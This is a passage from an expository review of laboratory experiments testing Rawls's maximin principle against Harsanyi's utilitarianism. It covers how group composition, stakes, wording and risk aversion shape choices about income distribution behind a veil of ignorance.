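Men and women in the American study differed somewhat in their initial preferences. The averages for the 64 mixed groups imply that about one man in five ranked "no redistribution" first, compared with about one woman in ten. Roughly 8 percent of the men and 11 percent of the women ranked maximizing the floor first. Neither sex came close to a majority for Rawls's rule or for Harsanyi's.

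Karpowitz and colleagues were more interested in whether women could make their views count. They expected women to speak less and seem less influential in groups that had few women and decided by majority vote. They expected a unanimity requirement to help, because the men would then need every woman's consent. Both predictions held. The gap between men and women disappeared in groups with few women that had to be unanimous, and also in groups with many women that decided by majority vote.

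In *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?*, a second analysis of the same groups, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert asked whether this affected what groups discussed and decided. They counted references to children, families, the poor and the needy, which surveys suggest are higher priorities for women than for men. Under majority rule, women mentioned these subjects more often in groups with more women. Mendelberg and colleagues also link these conditions to more generous decisions toward the poor.

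The evidence is weaker for generosity than for speech. The online appendix to *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?* compares mixed groups with three or four women to those with one or two, adjusting for site and for whether most members were liberal.

| Voting rule | Mixed groups | Extra floor when most members were women | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 31 | $3,578 | $2,050 |
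| Unanimity | 33 | $87 | $2,498 |

The $3,578 difference is statistically significant only because the researchers tested for a difference only in the direction they had predicted. With so few groups, the data are compatible with anything from a slightly lower floor to one nearly $8,000 higher. They also do not establish that the voting rule changes the effect of having more women, because the two estimates differ by about $3,500 and the standard error of that difference is about $3,200.

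In the same analysis, the difference between liberal and other groups was larger and followed the opposite pattern. Under unanimity, groups with a liberal majority set floors about $8,300 higher than the rest. Under majority rule, the difference was $42. It is hard to see why political views should matter only under unanimity and gender only under majority rule, and both patterns might well become less clear with more groups. But in both the Polish and American data, a group's membership can change the amount it guarantees much more easily than whether it wants a guarantee.

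*Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Substantive Representation?*, a conference paper presented in April 2026, reported an experiment that also randomized the gender composition of groups. It too found that women's presence led to better representation of their concerns.

### Who has taken part

These results provide little evidence about race. Mendelberg and colleagues used only non-Hispanic white participants because they expected race to interact strongly with gender, which would make the effect of gender harder to isolate. They also ran a pilot of 20 groups, with Hispanic participants at the western site and Black participants at the eastern one, but left it out of these analyses. The close match between the earlier and later rankings therefore does not show that Americans of different races want the same rule, let alone the same minimum.

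Douglas Bond and Jong Chul Park tested Rawls's theory in Korea and the United States, and other researchers studied the question in Australia and the Philippines. But the detailed comparisons of floors come from university students in three countries and from the later American study, whose participants were mostly young adults. Few people with little money or schooling, and few people in the poorest countries, have taken part in group experiments of this kind.

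Those groups would provide a much harder test of the claim that everyone shares the rule and only the number varies. Where no available distribution gives everyone a decent living, a floor set at a decent living has the same result as maximin, Rawls's rule. People close to that situation might name a low floor that their society could afford, leaving room for higher incomes above it. Or they might name what a family needs to live on, even if their society couldn't afford it, and so end up with maximin in practice.

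## Did the design of the experiments produce the result?

The Polish and later American studies borrowed Frohlich and Oppenheimer's four rules and much of their procedure. If that procedure steered people away from maximin, it could have done so in all of these studies. Four features might have done this: the floor constraint left its amount blank, the booklet described maximin unattractively, a bad draw cost only a few dollars, and students knew the odds of the draw. Other experiments changed each of these features, at least roughly. Only changing the cost of a bad draw clearly led people to make choices that favoured the worst-off more, and that result fits a floor constraint as well as maximin.

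### A rule with a blank in it

Depending on the amount a group chose for the floor, a floor constraint could select the same distribution as average maximization or maximin. On the booklet's sample problem, 52 of the 61 dollar amounts for the floor would have matched one or the other. The 78 percent support for a floor constraint therefore combines several different views.

The unanimity requirement also helped the floor constraint, because people on both sides found it acceptable. Frohlich and Oppenheimer scored the rankings students gave just before the discussion, from 30 for first place to 0 for last. In the groups that went on to choose maximizing the average, the floor constraint scored 20.9, about a second place, compared with 22.3 for maximizing the average and 6.6 for maximizing the floor.

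Only one group chose Rawls's rule of maximizing the floor. The averages and standard deviations in the book imply that just one of the group's five members ranked that rule first before the discussion, while three ranked it last. All five ranked the floor constraint first or second.

The unanimity requirement can't fully explain the result, because 57 percent of the students ranked the floor constraint first at the start, before they had anyone to compromise with. But it does make maximin look less popular than it was. All five members of a group will seldom agree on a rule that one student in ten ranks first, so maximin's single win in 81 groups is compatible with a small minority favouring it.

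The groups could also depart from the menu, and a few did. Two Maryland groups tied their floor to the average income instead of naming a dollar figure. One of the groups that worked for its pay chose a range constraint of zero, which gave each member a fifth of what the group produced. Its members thought this was fair among five people who had arrived equally unprepared, but said they would never choose it for a larger society.

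Removing the named rules tests the effect of the menu more directly. Hörisch (2008), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, had 131 students in Mannheim choose privately how to divide money between two positions before a draw assigned them to one. The better position started with 12 units and the worse with none, and each unit taken from the first added only half a unit to the second. Maximin therefore meant 4 units each, while maximizing the average meant leaving all 12 units in the better position. Eighteen students (14 percent) chose the equal split, 36 (27 percent) chose the most unequal one, and the other 77 (59 percent) chose something in between. Some of those 77 may have wanted insurance and others more equality, but they chose intermediate splits without being offered a flexible rule or having to agree with anyone.

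### How the booklet described maximin

Students read in the booklet that maximizing the floor "considers only the welfare of the worst-off individual in society", and that nobody's income could rise unless the incomes of the worst-off rose too. This is stricter than the rule that determined the payoffs, which allowed a distribution with higher incomes further up if its floor was equally high. The description of the floor constraint emphasized the minimum it guaranteed, and the only comment on maximizing the average was that it also maximizes total income. A student reading quickly would have seen an obvious drawback only in maximizing the floor.

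If the description had misled students, the test and the paid choices should have helped to correct the misunderstanding, but maximin lost supporters during that part of the session. Maximin was hardly more popular in the later American study, whose handbook described it quite differently. Hörisch's students chose amounts rather than verbal principles, and 14 percent picked the maximin division. She also cites two studies in which individuals chose among whole societies, and 19 percent in one and 20 percent in the other chose consistently with the difference principle.

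The complaint about the wording is fair, and a better description might have led a few more participants to choose maximin. But the wording is a poor explanation for why most participants didn't choose it, since maximin remained a minority choice under all these presentations.

### When a bad draw costs more

Rawls thought that people behind the veil should not gamble for extra advantages when they might lose "much that is important" to them. A student who draws the lowest income class and goes home with a dollar has not lost anything that important. The political scientists Kaisa Herne and Maria Suojanen noted that in laboratory experiments generally, participants' incomes for the rest of their lives do not depend on the principle they choose.

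Frohlich and Oppenheimer proposed a check for this problem. If choices changed as the stakes rose, their experiments were probably not a good test of the theories. Their versions with losses and wider spreads passed this check. A later experiment in Taiwan did not raise the sums by much, but it changed how a low share would affect a person afterwards, and the choices changed a great deal.

In *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, Teng, Wang and Yang argue that earlier experimenters tested the wrong version of the difference principle. On their reading, Rawls wanted to protect people from losing primary goods, the means they need for whatever they go on to do, and final income is a poor substitute for these. They compare the problem to that of a poor family in India that needs its children to work in the fields, so the children lose their schooling and their chance of a better income later.

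To reproduce this in a laboratory, the researchers gave 201 students at National Taiwan University a task in which a low share had consequences. Each student had two minutes to move up to 48 sliders on a screen from 0 to exactly 50, and earned 30 units of experimental money for each success. In one practice round a number beside each slider showed its position, and in another the students judged it by eye. They completed 12.7 sliders on average with the numbers and 5.6 without them.

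The students then chose a division from a table like Hörisch's, scaled up. The options ranged from 240 units for the better position and none for the worse to 80 units each, and every 20 units taken from the better position added 10 to the worse. A draw assigned the positions and determined whose choice would count. Everyone then did the slider task again, but students saw the numbers, which represented primary goods, only if their share had reached a threshold. The threshold was 0, 35 or 75 units, depending on the version of the experiment.

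The table below gives total earnings from the division and the final slider round for a student who performs exactly at the practice averages.

| Threshold | Division chosen | Earnings in better position | Earnings in worse position | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 and 0 | 621 | 381 | 501 |
| 0 | 80 and 80 | 461 | 461 | 461 |
| 35 | 240 and 0 | 621 | 169 | 395 |
| 35 | 160 and 40 | 541 | 421 | 481 |
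| 35 | 80 and 80 | 461 | 461 | 461 |
| 75 | 240 and 0 | 621 | 169 | 395 |
| 75 | 80 and 80 | 461 | 461 | 461 |

With no threshold to meet, 10 of 70 students (14 percent) chose the equal split, almost exactly the share in Mannheim. With a threshold of 75, which only the equal split met for both positions, 33 of 61 (54 percent) chose it. So large a difference would almost never occur by chance. This is the best evidence that support for maximin was low in earlier experiments partly because a bad draw had only mild consequences. By Frohlich and Oppenheimer's own standard, it counts against treating their results as a good test of Rawls.

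This result is much weaker evidence for Rawls against Harsanyi, because the two theories recommend the same choice at that threshold. Moving from the most unequal division to the equal one lowers the average share from 120 units to 80, but it also raises a student's chance of seeing the numbers from one half to certainty. Students who see the numbers complete more sliders, at 30 units each, so the higher chance adds an average of 15 units for every extra slider. Three extra sliders are enough to make up for the 40-unit loss, and the average student gained about seven. Someone who cared only about her own expected earnings would therefore choose the equal split.

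Most of the students who chose the equal split seem to have had this reason to do so. Teng and colleagues used each student's practice scores, and a separate set of lottery choices that measured her attitude to risk, to estimate which choice would be best for her. For 22 of these 33 students, the equal split also maximized their own expected utility. The other 11 were 18 percent of all the students who faced the threshold, not much more than the 14 percent who chose equality when there was no threshold.

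Teng and colleagues see no conflict here, because they think Rawls recommends maximin as the way to maximize expected utility when the possible loss is severe enough. They can point out that only 2 of 51 students in this version refused every gamble in the lottery task, so a majority can choose the equal split without being extremely risk-averse. But on their reading, the difference principle follows from Harsanyi's method in special circumstances. Their reading also requires the parties to use probabilities, contrary to Rawls's own account.

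The threshold of 35 units separates the theories better. Under maximin, the best division is still 80 units each. But a division of 160 to 40 gives both people at least 35 units and has a higher average, so a floor constraint of 35 would select it. The share of students choosing it rose from 11 percent with no threshold to 21 percent, though a rise of that size could be chance. In a statistical model of all the choices at this threshold, students tended to pick divisions with higher expected utility for themselves, and adding a special preference for the equal split did not explain their choices better.

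Hare anticipated this result in a criticism of Rawls that Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote. He thought Rawls's arguments for maximin were really arguments for insuring against calamity. People insure their houses because losing everything in a fire would be disastrous, but they do not then spend the rest of their income on improving the worst thing that could happen to them. Similarly, a floor constraint protects people from disastrous losses and then leaves room for larger gains. It coincides with maximin only when protecting everyone requires all the available redistribution, as it did at the threshold of 75.

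The sums in the Taiwanese experiment were still small. Seeing the numbers was worth about $2.40 to the average student. The design was distinctive because a slightly low share led to a much larger loss, as it can when someone falls just short of the rent or a school fee. Offering students $400 instead of $40 would not by itself create this kind of loss.

Teng and colleagues also tested whether people would share a primary good equally when there was no threshold. In 2018 and 2019 they replaced the numbers with a margin of error, which allowed a slider to count if it came close enough to 50. Students could give the better position a margin of 6 and the worse none, give both a margin of 2, or choose a division in between. They expected to complete almost as many sliders on average under the equal division (11.6) as under the most unequal one (12.1).

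Only 14 of the 40 students (35 percent) who divided only margins chose the equal division. Among 38 others who first divided only money, 21 percent did, a difference that chance could easily produce. When those 38 then divided margins, 66 percent chose equality, so having just made a similar decision may matter more than which good is being divided. Another 50 students made two decisions at the same time, one about margins alone and one about margins combined with money. Equality was chosen by 30 percent in one decision and 14 percent in the other, but the paper is inconsistent about which was which. Because the results vary so much, these later sessions provide little evidence that people are reliably more egalitarian about primary goods than about money.

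### When people don't know the odds

Unlike Rawls's parties, most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students knew that a fair draw would assign their positions. If people are more cautious when the odds are unknown, this knowledge could have reduced the number of votes for maximin.

*Preferences for equity in health behind a veil of ignorance* (Andersson and Lyttkens, 1999) tested this with years of life instead of money. Participants imagined themselves behind a veil and chose among distributions of life years between two groups in a society. Some knew the probability of belonging to each group and others did not, but preferences did not differ between the two versions. In both, participants gave more weight to an extra year the fewer years a group had compared with the other. Maximin is the extreme form of this pattern, so the finding doesn't rule it out, but hiding the probabilities did not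 bring people closer to it.

One plausible reason is that people who are told nothing about the odds assume they are equal. That assumption is hard to avoid when there are only two groups. This would support Harsanyi's account of how people fill in missing information, although Rawls could reply that they aren't justified in filling it in. Nobody gained or lost any years of life in the experiments, and people might be more cautious if real years were at stake.

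Frohlich and Oppenheimer's own data include a second, rougher test. The 18 groups that worked for their incomes did not know what the task would be, so they had no draw with fixed odds to rely on. One participant said that he might earn the maximum or might lack the skills to earn a penny. None of these groups chose maximin. Unknown odds were not the only difference, since these groups also read about taxes and skipped the individual choices for money. But nothing in either study suggests that the known odds of a lottery explain why maximin did so badly.

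### Two studies with majorities for maximin

Two psychological studies seem to contradict all of this. In the first, *Effects of knowledge of self-interest and social relationship* (Curtis, 1979), people played a game and divided a reward with another player. Hörisch describes the game as a test of motor skill and the reward as $3, split between the higher scorer and the lower. She reports that 52 percent of participants who did not know which score was theirs chose in line with maximin, compared with 13 percent of those who did.

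Curtis drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that few subjects followed Rawls's principle. The two statements are compatible, because an equal split of a fixed $3 is a very easy version of maximin. The total stays the same however the players divide it, so someone who maximizes the average payoff has no objection to an equal split, and anyone even slightly averse to risk will prefer it. Maximin becomes distinctive when protecting the lower share means giving up some of the total. When Curtis's subjects could increase the total by departing from the division they thought fairest, most did.

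Subjects' feelings about each other may have raised the number of equal splits further. Curtis led them to like or dislike the other player beforehand. Those who did not know their scores ignored performance when they liked the other person, as people often do among friends. Frohlich and Oppenheimer, by contrast, chose students who did not know one another well.

The second study, *Judgments of Social Justice* (Mitchell, Tetlock and colleagues, 1993), asked people to compare imaginary societies that differed in average income, how widely incomes varied and how closely wealth followed effort. According to Hörisch, an even higher share, between 65 and 83 percent, chose the difference principle, depending on the link between effort and wealth. She notes that the decisions were unpaid and participation was compulsory.

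In *Trade-Offs in Fairness and Preference Judgments*, Ordoñez and Mellers (1993), who had both worked on these experiments, found that people's fairness rankings mainly followed equality when effort had little to do with income, and average income when the connection was strong. This cannot by itself explain why Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups were so much less favourable to maximin, because a lottery doesn't reward effort and so should have made them more egalitarian. It might help explain the difference if the students forgot the lottery and thought about people earning a living, as many of their discussions suggest they did.

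The way the societies were displayed is a more likely cause. Each imaginary society appeared as four average incomes, one for each quarter of the population, and societies with a narrower spread of incomes also had a higher income in the bottom quarter. Someone who disliked inequality would therefore make the same choices as someone who cared only about the poorest. Ordoñez and Mellers separated these motives in a new experiment, in which 80 Berkeley students judged every pair of eight societies. The lowest salary was the best predictor of the fairness ranking for 34 percent of the students, the spread of salaries for 41 percent, and the average salary for 25 percent. When they were asked where they would prefer to live, the lowest salary was the best predictor for 43 percent.

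They then also varied the link between work and salary. Among 70 more students, that link was the best predictor of fairness judgments for 74 percent, and the lowest salary was the best predictor for the other 26 percent. Even those figures probably overstate support for maximin. The lowest salary was always either $5,000 or $15,000, and the students had read that the poverty level was $15,000, so a person who only wanted to keep everyone out of poverty would have favoured the same societies as a follower of Rawls.

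The majorities for maximin therefore appeared under rather special conditions. In Curtis's experiment, equality cost nothing, and at the highest threshold in Taiwan, it raised average earnings. In the study by Mitchell and colleagues, the judges had no money at stake, and they could not favour a narrow spread without also favouring a high minimum.

### What a fairer test would change

A better experiment would show people actual distributions and make sure the main rules select different ones. The loss at the bottom would have to be severe but unlikely. In the Taiwanese experiment, each student had a 50% chance of the worse position, so even someone maximizing the average wanted protection against it.

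Suppose instead that ten people will share one of three distributions, and that anyone who ends up with less than $40 loses something important. The amounts already include this loss. In the first distribution, nine people get $100 and one gets $10. In the second, nine get $90 and one gets $40. In the third, nine get $60 and one gets $55. The averages are $91, $85 and $59.50. Average maximization selects the first distribution, a floor constraint of $40 selects the second, and maximin selects the third, so the choice would distinguish a group that wanted only to prevent disaster from a group of Rawlsians.

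Experimenters should have people make this choice privately before any group discussion, describe each option in equally neutral terms, and tell only some participants the odds. Letting participants combine principles would also help. *Doing Rawls Justice* (Michelbach and colleagues, 2003) found that people judging income distributions impartially tended to use several principles at once, though a considerable minority ordered the principles in a way consistent with maximin.

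Rawls could still object that he never meant the difference principle to be applied alone. He put fair equality of opportunity ahead of it, and most experimenters leave opportunity out. *Decisions behind the veil* describes an experiment that includes opportunity and can detect whether people give one principle strict priority over another. Participants widely supported both fair opportunity and utilitarianism, but they gave priority to utilitarianism, the reverse of the order Rawls proposed.

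## Do people choose equality because they fear risk or because they dislike inequality?

Behind a veil, a more equal distribution is also a safer gamble. A student who votes for one may want to protect herself or may dislike unequal outcomes, and her vote is the same either way. To separate these motives, experimenters compare choices behind the veil with choices about the same gamble when nobody else is affected. On average the two are nearly the same, which suggests that most of the apparent taste for equality is caution. But some people want more equality when another person is involved, and others want less.

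### One choice, two explanations

In an example from *Biases in choices about fairness*, 2 percent of a society lives in poverty, which is a fact about inequality. For someone choosing behind the veil of ignorance, it is also a 2 percent risk of being poor.

In Hörisch's experiment with students in Mannheim, fear of risk and dislike of inequality could lead to exactly the same choice. A student could leave one position with 12 units and the other with 0, equalize them at 4 each, or choose something in between. Half of every unit she transferred was lost.

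Suppose she chooses 4 and 4. If she cares only about her own payoff, she must be strongly averse to risk. Under the usual formula, with transfers in whole units, her coefficient of relative risk aversion has to be nearly 4 or higher. But a student who doesn't mind risk could make the same choice. Moving from 12 and 0 to 4 and 4 lowers her expected payoff from 6 units to 4 and closes a gap of 12 units, so she would choose it if she were willing to give up more than a sixth of a unit for each unit by which the gap narrowed. Economists call this willingness inequality aversion, as long as it doesn't come from a fear of ending up poor.

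Utilitarians dismissed maximin as a rule that only infinitely risk-averse people would follow. Hörisch points out that this objection assumes people care only about their own payoffs. If they also dislike inequality, they can choose the maximin division whatever their attitude to risk.

We can tell the two students apart by removing the other person and offering each student the same gamble. The cautious student still chooses 4 and 4 because she wants the insurance. The student who minded only the inequality switches to 12 and 0 because, with no one else involved, the gamble can't create inequality.

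### The same gamble with and without another person

Hörisch had 167 students make this solitary choice. Each decided how much she would receive under two equally likely outcomes, and nobody received the money for the outcome that didn't occur. Of these, 131 also made the choice behind the veil, where a second student received the other share. The remaining 36 played a dictator game, in which a person who knows she is in the better position decides how much to give to someone who has no say. Each unit was worth one euro. The order of the tasks made no detectable difference.

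| | Dictator game | Behind the veil | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average units transferred | 1.61 | 3.48 | 3.07 |
| Average for men | 0.76 | 2.81 | 2.72 |
| Average for women | 2.37 | 5.00 | 3.69 |
| Share choosing 4 and 4 | | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Share choosing 12 and 0 | | 27.5% | 32.3% |

Students transferred more than twice as much behind the veil as when they knew they had the better position. Fear of risk alone could explain most of that increase, because students moved almost as many units to a bad outcome when only their own payoff was at stake.

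The remaining difference of 0.41 units is not statistically significant in a comparison of all the veil choices with all the solitary ones (p = 0.203). But 131 students made both choices, and comparing each student's two choices removes the large differences between people. The difference is then statistically significant (p = 0.037).

The equal split was about three times as common behind the veil as in the solitary choice. Of the 18 students who chose it behind the veil, 14 did not insure fully when alone, and only three chose the equal split both times. So extreme caution can't explain most of the maximin choices in this experiment. This is good evidence against the utilitarian objection, although it concerns only about one student in nine.

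The presence of a second person can also push transfers down. A student who insures herself when choosing alone wastes only her own money, but behind the veil she also reduces the two students' total payoff, which matters to her if she cares about efficiency in the sense of maximizing that total. Compared with their solitary choices, 35 percent of the students transferred more behind the veil, 21 percent transferred less and 44 percent transferred the same amount. The average increase was small because these changes partly cancelled out.

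### Men, women and a change of wording

Women account for nearly all of the increase. Of the 40 women, 60 percent transferred more behind the veil than alone, and 17.5 percent transferred less. Of the 91 men, 24 percent transferred more and 23 percent transferred less. The difference between the two tasks is statistically significant for women (p = 0.006) but not for men (p = 0.790).

Successive versions of Hörisch's paper differ on whose choices reflected a preference for equality. In January 2007, Hörisch wrote that only the women showed an increased concern for equality. In the 2008 version, men chose equality "mostly for insurance purposes", while women also chose it because they preferred equality. The abstract of the version published in 2010, under the name Schildberg-Hörisch, does not mention sex and attributes a preference for equality beyond insurance to "many subjects".

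It is reasonable to be cautious about the sex difference, because there were only 40 women and, in a regression on all the choices, the extra increase among women falls just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.053). But the men's choices show little sign of a tendency that someone who read only the published abstract might think was spread across the whole sample. Some men may have wanted more equality and others a larger total, or they may have had no such preferences and just answered a little differently the second time. Each student made only one choice of each kind, which isn't enough to tell.

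### The case for risk alone

In *Risk versus Social Preferences under the Veil of Ignorance*, Frignani and Ponti (2012) reached the simpler conclusion that risk aversion is enough to explain what people choose behind the veil. In Alicante, they assigned each of 192 students to one of three versions of a task. In every version, students made 24 choices from menus of four options, each with a high prize and a low one. In the dictator version, they knew which prize would be theirs. In the veil version, they had an even chance of either prize, and another student got the other. In the lottery version, the odds were the same, but nobody got the other prize.

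In the veil and lottery versions, Frignani and Ponti assumed that a student valued an option at

average prize − γ × (high prize − low prize)/2.

The second part is γ times the standard deviation, which for two equally likely prizes is half the gap between them. The number γ measures how much a student dislikes the gap. In the lottery version, γ can reflect only risk aversion, but in the veil version it can also reflect inequality aversion. The dictator version replaces the average with the student's own prize, so γ reflects only inequality aversion there.

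In *Social vs. risk preferences under the veil of ignorance*, the working paper behind the article, Frignani and Ponti (2011) estimated γ at 0.347 behind the veil, 0.316 in the lottery and 0.267 in the dictator game. To narrow a gap by 10 pesetas, a typical student would give up about 1.7 pesetas of the average prize behind the veil and 1.6 in the lottery. The difference between the veil and the lottery was not statistically significant, but the standard errors are large enough that inequality aversion could account for as much as a fifth of the veil figure.

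The students' questionnaires mostly support the emphasis on risk. Students who picked more of the risky options in a separate set of lotteries were less averse to gaps between payoffs both behind the veil and in the lottery version, but not in the dictator game. However, students who thought it unfair to pay a secretary more for working faster were slightly more averse to gaps behind the veil but not in the lottery version. This is some evidence for a dislike of inequality, because an opinion about fair pay shouldn't matter behind the veil if people there think only of their own risk.

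Behind the veil, the women in Alicante were slightly less averse to inequality than the men, whereas in Mannheim the women were more averse. This is another reason not to draw strong conclusions about the sex difference.

The main weakness of the experiment is that each student took part in only one version, so Frignani and Ponti could compare only groups. If half the students wanted more equality when another person was involved and the other half wanted less, the groups would have similar averages, and fear of risk would seem to fully explain their choices.

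### Eighty decisions each

Heufer, Shachat and Xu (2025), in *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance*, designed an experiment that could detect such differences. Each of 92 students at Xiamen University made 40 choices behind a veil and 40 matching choices alone. In both sets, the student divided a budget z between a lower payoff x and a higher payoff y, subject to

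qx + y = z.

The price q is how much the higher payoff falls when the lower one rises by one unit. It ranged from 1 to 5, and the budget from 50 to 260. Hörisch's problem has the same form, with a price of 2 and a budget of 12. Students chose by moving a slider, which changed the size and proportions of a pie chart, and they could not make x larger than y. A coin toss decided which payoff the student got. In decisions behind the veil, another student got the other payoff. The experimenters paid each student for one of the 80 decisions, drawn at random.

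A student who cares only about her own payoff should make the same choice behind the veil as when she chooses for herself alone. A student who gives more to the poorer person behind the veil than to her own bad outcome when alone has a taste for equality, and one who gives less has a taste for a larger total.

In the 2022 version of the paper, Heufer and colleagues report that students assigned nearly the same average amount to the poorer person (30.26) and to their own bad outcome (30.38). Someone who saw only these averages would have concluded, as Frignani and Ponti did, that risk alone mattered.

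The individual choices show a different pattern. The researchers tested whether the average of each student's 40 paired differences differed from zero. Of the 92 students, 24 gave significantly more to the poorer person and 17 gave significantly less. If nobody had cared about the other person, about five students would have shown a significant difference by chance, rather than 41.

The average difference could also miss some students' preferences. A student who favoured equality when it reduced the total only a little, and a larger total when equality reduced it a lot, might have an average difference of zero. The researchers therefore also looked for direct reversals. Suppose a student with a budget of 110 and a price of 2 chooses payoffs of 30 and 50 when she is alone, though she could have had 20 and 70. Behind the veil, with the same options, she chooses 20 and 70. She has refused a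 riskier option with a higher average for herself, then accepted it when another person would get the other payoff. This is evidence that she values a larger total, while the opposite reversal would be evidence that she values equality.

The next table shows how many students each method put in each group. "Mixed" students made reversals in both directions.

| Method | More equality | Larger total | No difference | Mixed |
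|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 24 (26%) | 17 (18%) | 51 (55%) | |
| Reversals, no allowance for error | 30 (33%) | 26 (28%) | 16 (17%) | 20 (22%) |
| Reversals, 2.5% allowance | 16 (17%) | 22 (24%) | 47 (51%) | 7 (8%) |
| Reversals, 5% allowance | 13 (14%) | 13 (14%) | 65 (71%) | 1 (1%) |

The share of students who treated the two problems alike ranges from 17 to 71 percent, depending on how much error the method allows. The low figure is hard to believe, because one careless movement of the slider could put a self-interested student in another group. With a 5 percent allowance, reversals that are small relative to the budget don't count, though some may be deliberate. Students who wanted equality and students who wanted a larger total appear under every version of the method, in roughly similar numbers, but these data can't establish exactly how common they are.

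Confusion probably doesn't explain the differences. Heufer and colleagues checked whether each student's choices were consistent with stable preferences. On an index where 1 is perfect consistency, the students averaged about 0.95 in each problem, compared with 0.80 for simulated random choices from the same options.

When the researchers fitted a model that allowed for biased weighting of the odds, 56 of the 64 students they could analyse chose as if the higher payoff were more likely than the lower one. The typical student behaved as though her chance of the lower payoff were about 32 percent, although she knew that a fair coin would decide. Harsanyi's impartial chooser is supposed to give every position equal weight, but these students gave more weight to the better one. The bias was much the same in both problems, so it does not explain the difference between them.

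A student might also choose more safely behind the veil because she feels responsible for another person's gamble, even if she doesn't mind inequality. Heufer and colleagues reply that in most studies, people choosing a gamble that gives them and someone else the same result are no more cautious than when they choose only for themselves. Frignani and Ponti suggest using that arrangement in a veil experiment. Both students would win the same prize, high or low, so each would still face the full risk but their prizes would always be equal. Any extra caution that remained could not come from a dislike of unequal outcomes.

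### Whether cautious people are also egalitarian

Heufer and colleagues were surprised to find that students' attitudes to risk did not predict whether they wanted equality, wanted a larger total or showed no difference. When they chose alone, all three groups responded to prices and budgets in much the same way. The tests failed to find a difference between groups (p = 0.16 and 0.11), but some groups had fewer than 20 members, so the result does not establish that attitudes to risk and inequality are unrelated.

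Other studies have found a connection, in both directions. In Mannheim, the students who transferred less behind the veil than alone were much more risk-averse than those who transferred more. Part of this difference arises because a student who transfers the sensible maximum of 8 units when alone has little reason to transfer more behind the veil, while one who transfers nothing when alone can only transfer the same amount or more.

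In *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005) measured risk aversion and inequality aversion separately, using choices between lotteries and between imagined societies. Ferrer i Carbonell and Ramos (2019) note that participants who were more risk-averse also tended to be more inequality-averse.

A shared concern with the worst outcome might link people's choices about distribution to their choices about risk. Tatsuya Kameda and colleagues (2016) had people divide payoffs among three others and also choose lotteries for themselves. People who chose maximin divisions, which give the worst-off person as much as possible, often chose the lottery with the best worst outcome for themselves. People who preferred the largest total for others preferred riskier lotteries with higher average winnings. Even those who did not choose maximin tended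 to pay attention to the lowest payoff in both tasks.

Nobody had told the participants to imagine a veil, but when they attended to the lowest payoff, brain scans showed activity in the right temporoparietal junction, a region that researchers associate with taking another perspective. Kameda and colleagues suggested that people imagine themselves in the worst position whether a stranger or their own future self might occupy it. The behaviour supports this idea better than the scans do, since activity in one region can accompany more than one kind of thought.

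These results are compatible with those from Xiamen, because the two experiments measured different things. Kameda and colleagues compared how people treated others with how they gambled. Heufer and colleagues subtracted the gamble from the choice behind the veil and tested whether the remainder depended on attitudes to risk. If concern about the worst outcome affects both choices equally, it will make them similar, and subtracting one from the other will remove it.

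Subtracting the solitary choice from the choice behind the veil treats everything the two have in common as fear for oneself. Some of it may instead be a general way of weighing bad outcomes, which a person would apply to other people's lives as readily as to her own.

### When whole incomes are at stake

In Sweden, Carlsson and colleagues used imagined societies with much larger incomes than a laboratory can pay. The median coefficient of relative risk aversion was between 2 and 3. A person with a coefficient in that range would accept roughly $25,000 to $27,000 for certain in place of an even chance of $20,000 or $40,000. Apart from any aversion to risk, most people would also give up some income to live in a more equal society. Women and left-wing voters were more averse to both risk and inequality.

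Risk aversion of that size would by itself lead a self-interested person to choose the compromise distribution in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's sample problem. A separate dislike of inequality still matters in theory. If everyone behind the veil cares only about her own income, raising one person's income without lowering anyone else's can never make a society less attractive, but it can if people also dislike inequality. Carlsson and colleagues allow for this possibility, and in their simulations an increase in a very high income could reduce welfare.

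In *Choosing from behind a veil of ignorance in India*, Carlsson, Gupta and Johansson-Stenman (2003) found a median of about 3 for what they call social inequality aversion among Indian students, regardless of caste. But the students made their choices behind a veil, with no solitary gamble for comparison. Hörisch notes that reading such choices as a preference for equality requires assuming that the students did not mind risk. The figure therefore combines risk aversion and inequality aversion, and can't be used to measure either one separately.

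Surveys in which people trade average income against equality have produced similar numbers. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) cites average coefficients of 2.9 for a sample of students and 3.27 for a representative sample in Ontario, but notes that how the choices are presented can affect the answers. The similarity is suggestive but not conclusive, because people can make the same trade for different reasons.

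A coefficient of 2 or 3 implies far more caution than students showed with real money. In Mannheim, a self-interested student with such a coefficient would have transferred 7 units, but the average transfer was about 3 alone and 3.5 behind the veil. In Xiamen, the median coefficient was close to 1 in both problems, with the same formula and even odds. The size of the sums probably explains much of the difference. Laboratory payments may therefore understate how much risk aversion, and perhaps inequality aversion, would contribute to a choice about incomes.

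One study suggests that dislike of inequality can be a stronger motive than fear of risk when the outcome is a person's whole quality of life. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 adults chosen to match the UK population in age, sex and party support. Participants read descriptions of five imaginary people, from someone who loved her job and saw plenty of her family to someone who was lonely and too ill to work, and rated how satisfied each would be with life. They then faced gambles among such lives. Some were personal medical decisions, in which they could keep a guaranteed situation or take a gamble that might leave them better off, worse off or, in some cases, dead. Others were choices between societies in which they did not know their own place.

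Most participants were averse to risk in the personal decisions and even more averse to inequality in the social ones. These preferences were unrelated to participants' politics, unlike in the Swedish study.

Nobody's life depended on the answers, so respondents gave up nothing by being generous. The two kinds of question also differed in setting as well as in the presence of other people. One concerned medical treatment and the other a society, and people may accept risks in a hospital that they would refuse elsewhere. The study by Cooper and colleagues gives reason to doubt that the small inequality aversion found with small payments holds for everything people care about, but its comparison is less well controlled than those in Mannheim and Xiamen.

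### How much is left for inequality aversion

The experiments with real money allow a rough estimate of the share of the preference for equality that caution can explain. If the choice people make for themselves alone measures caution, this share is that choice divided by the one they make behind the veil.

| Experiment | Measure | Alone | Behind the veil | Share explained by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
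| Hörisch, all students | Units transferred | 3.07 | 3.48 | 88% |
| Hörisch, men | Units transferred | 2.72 | 2.81 | 97% |
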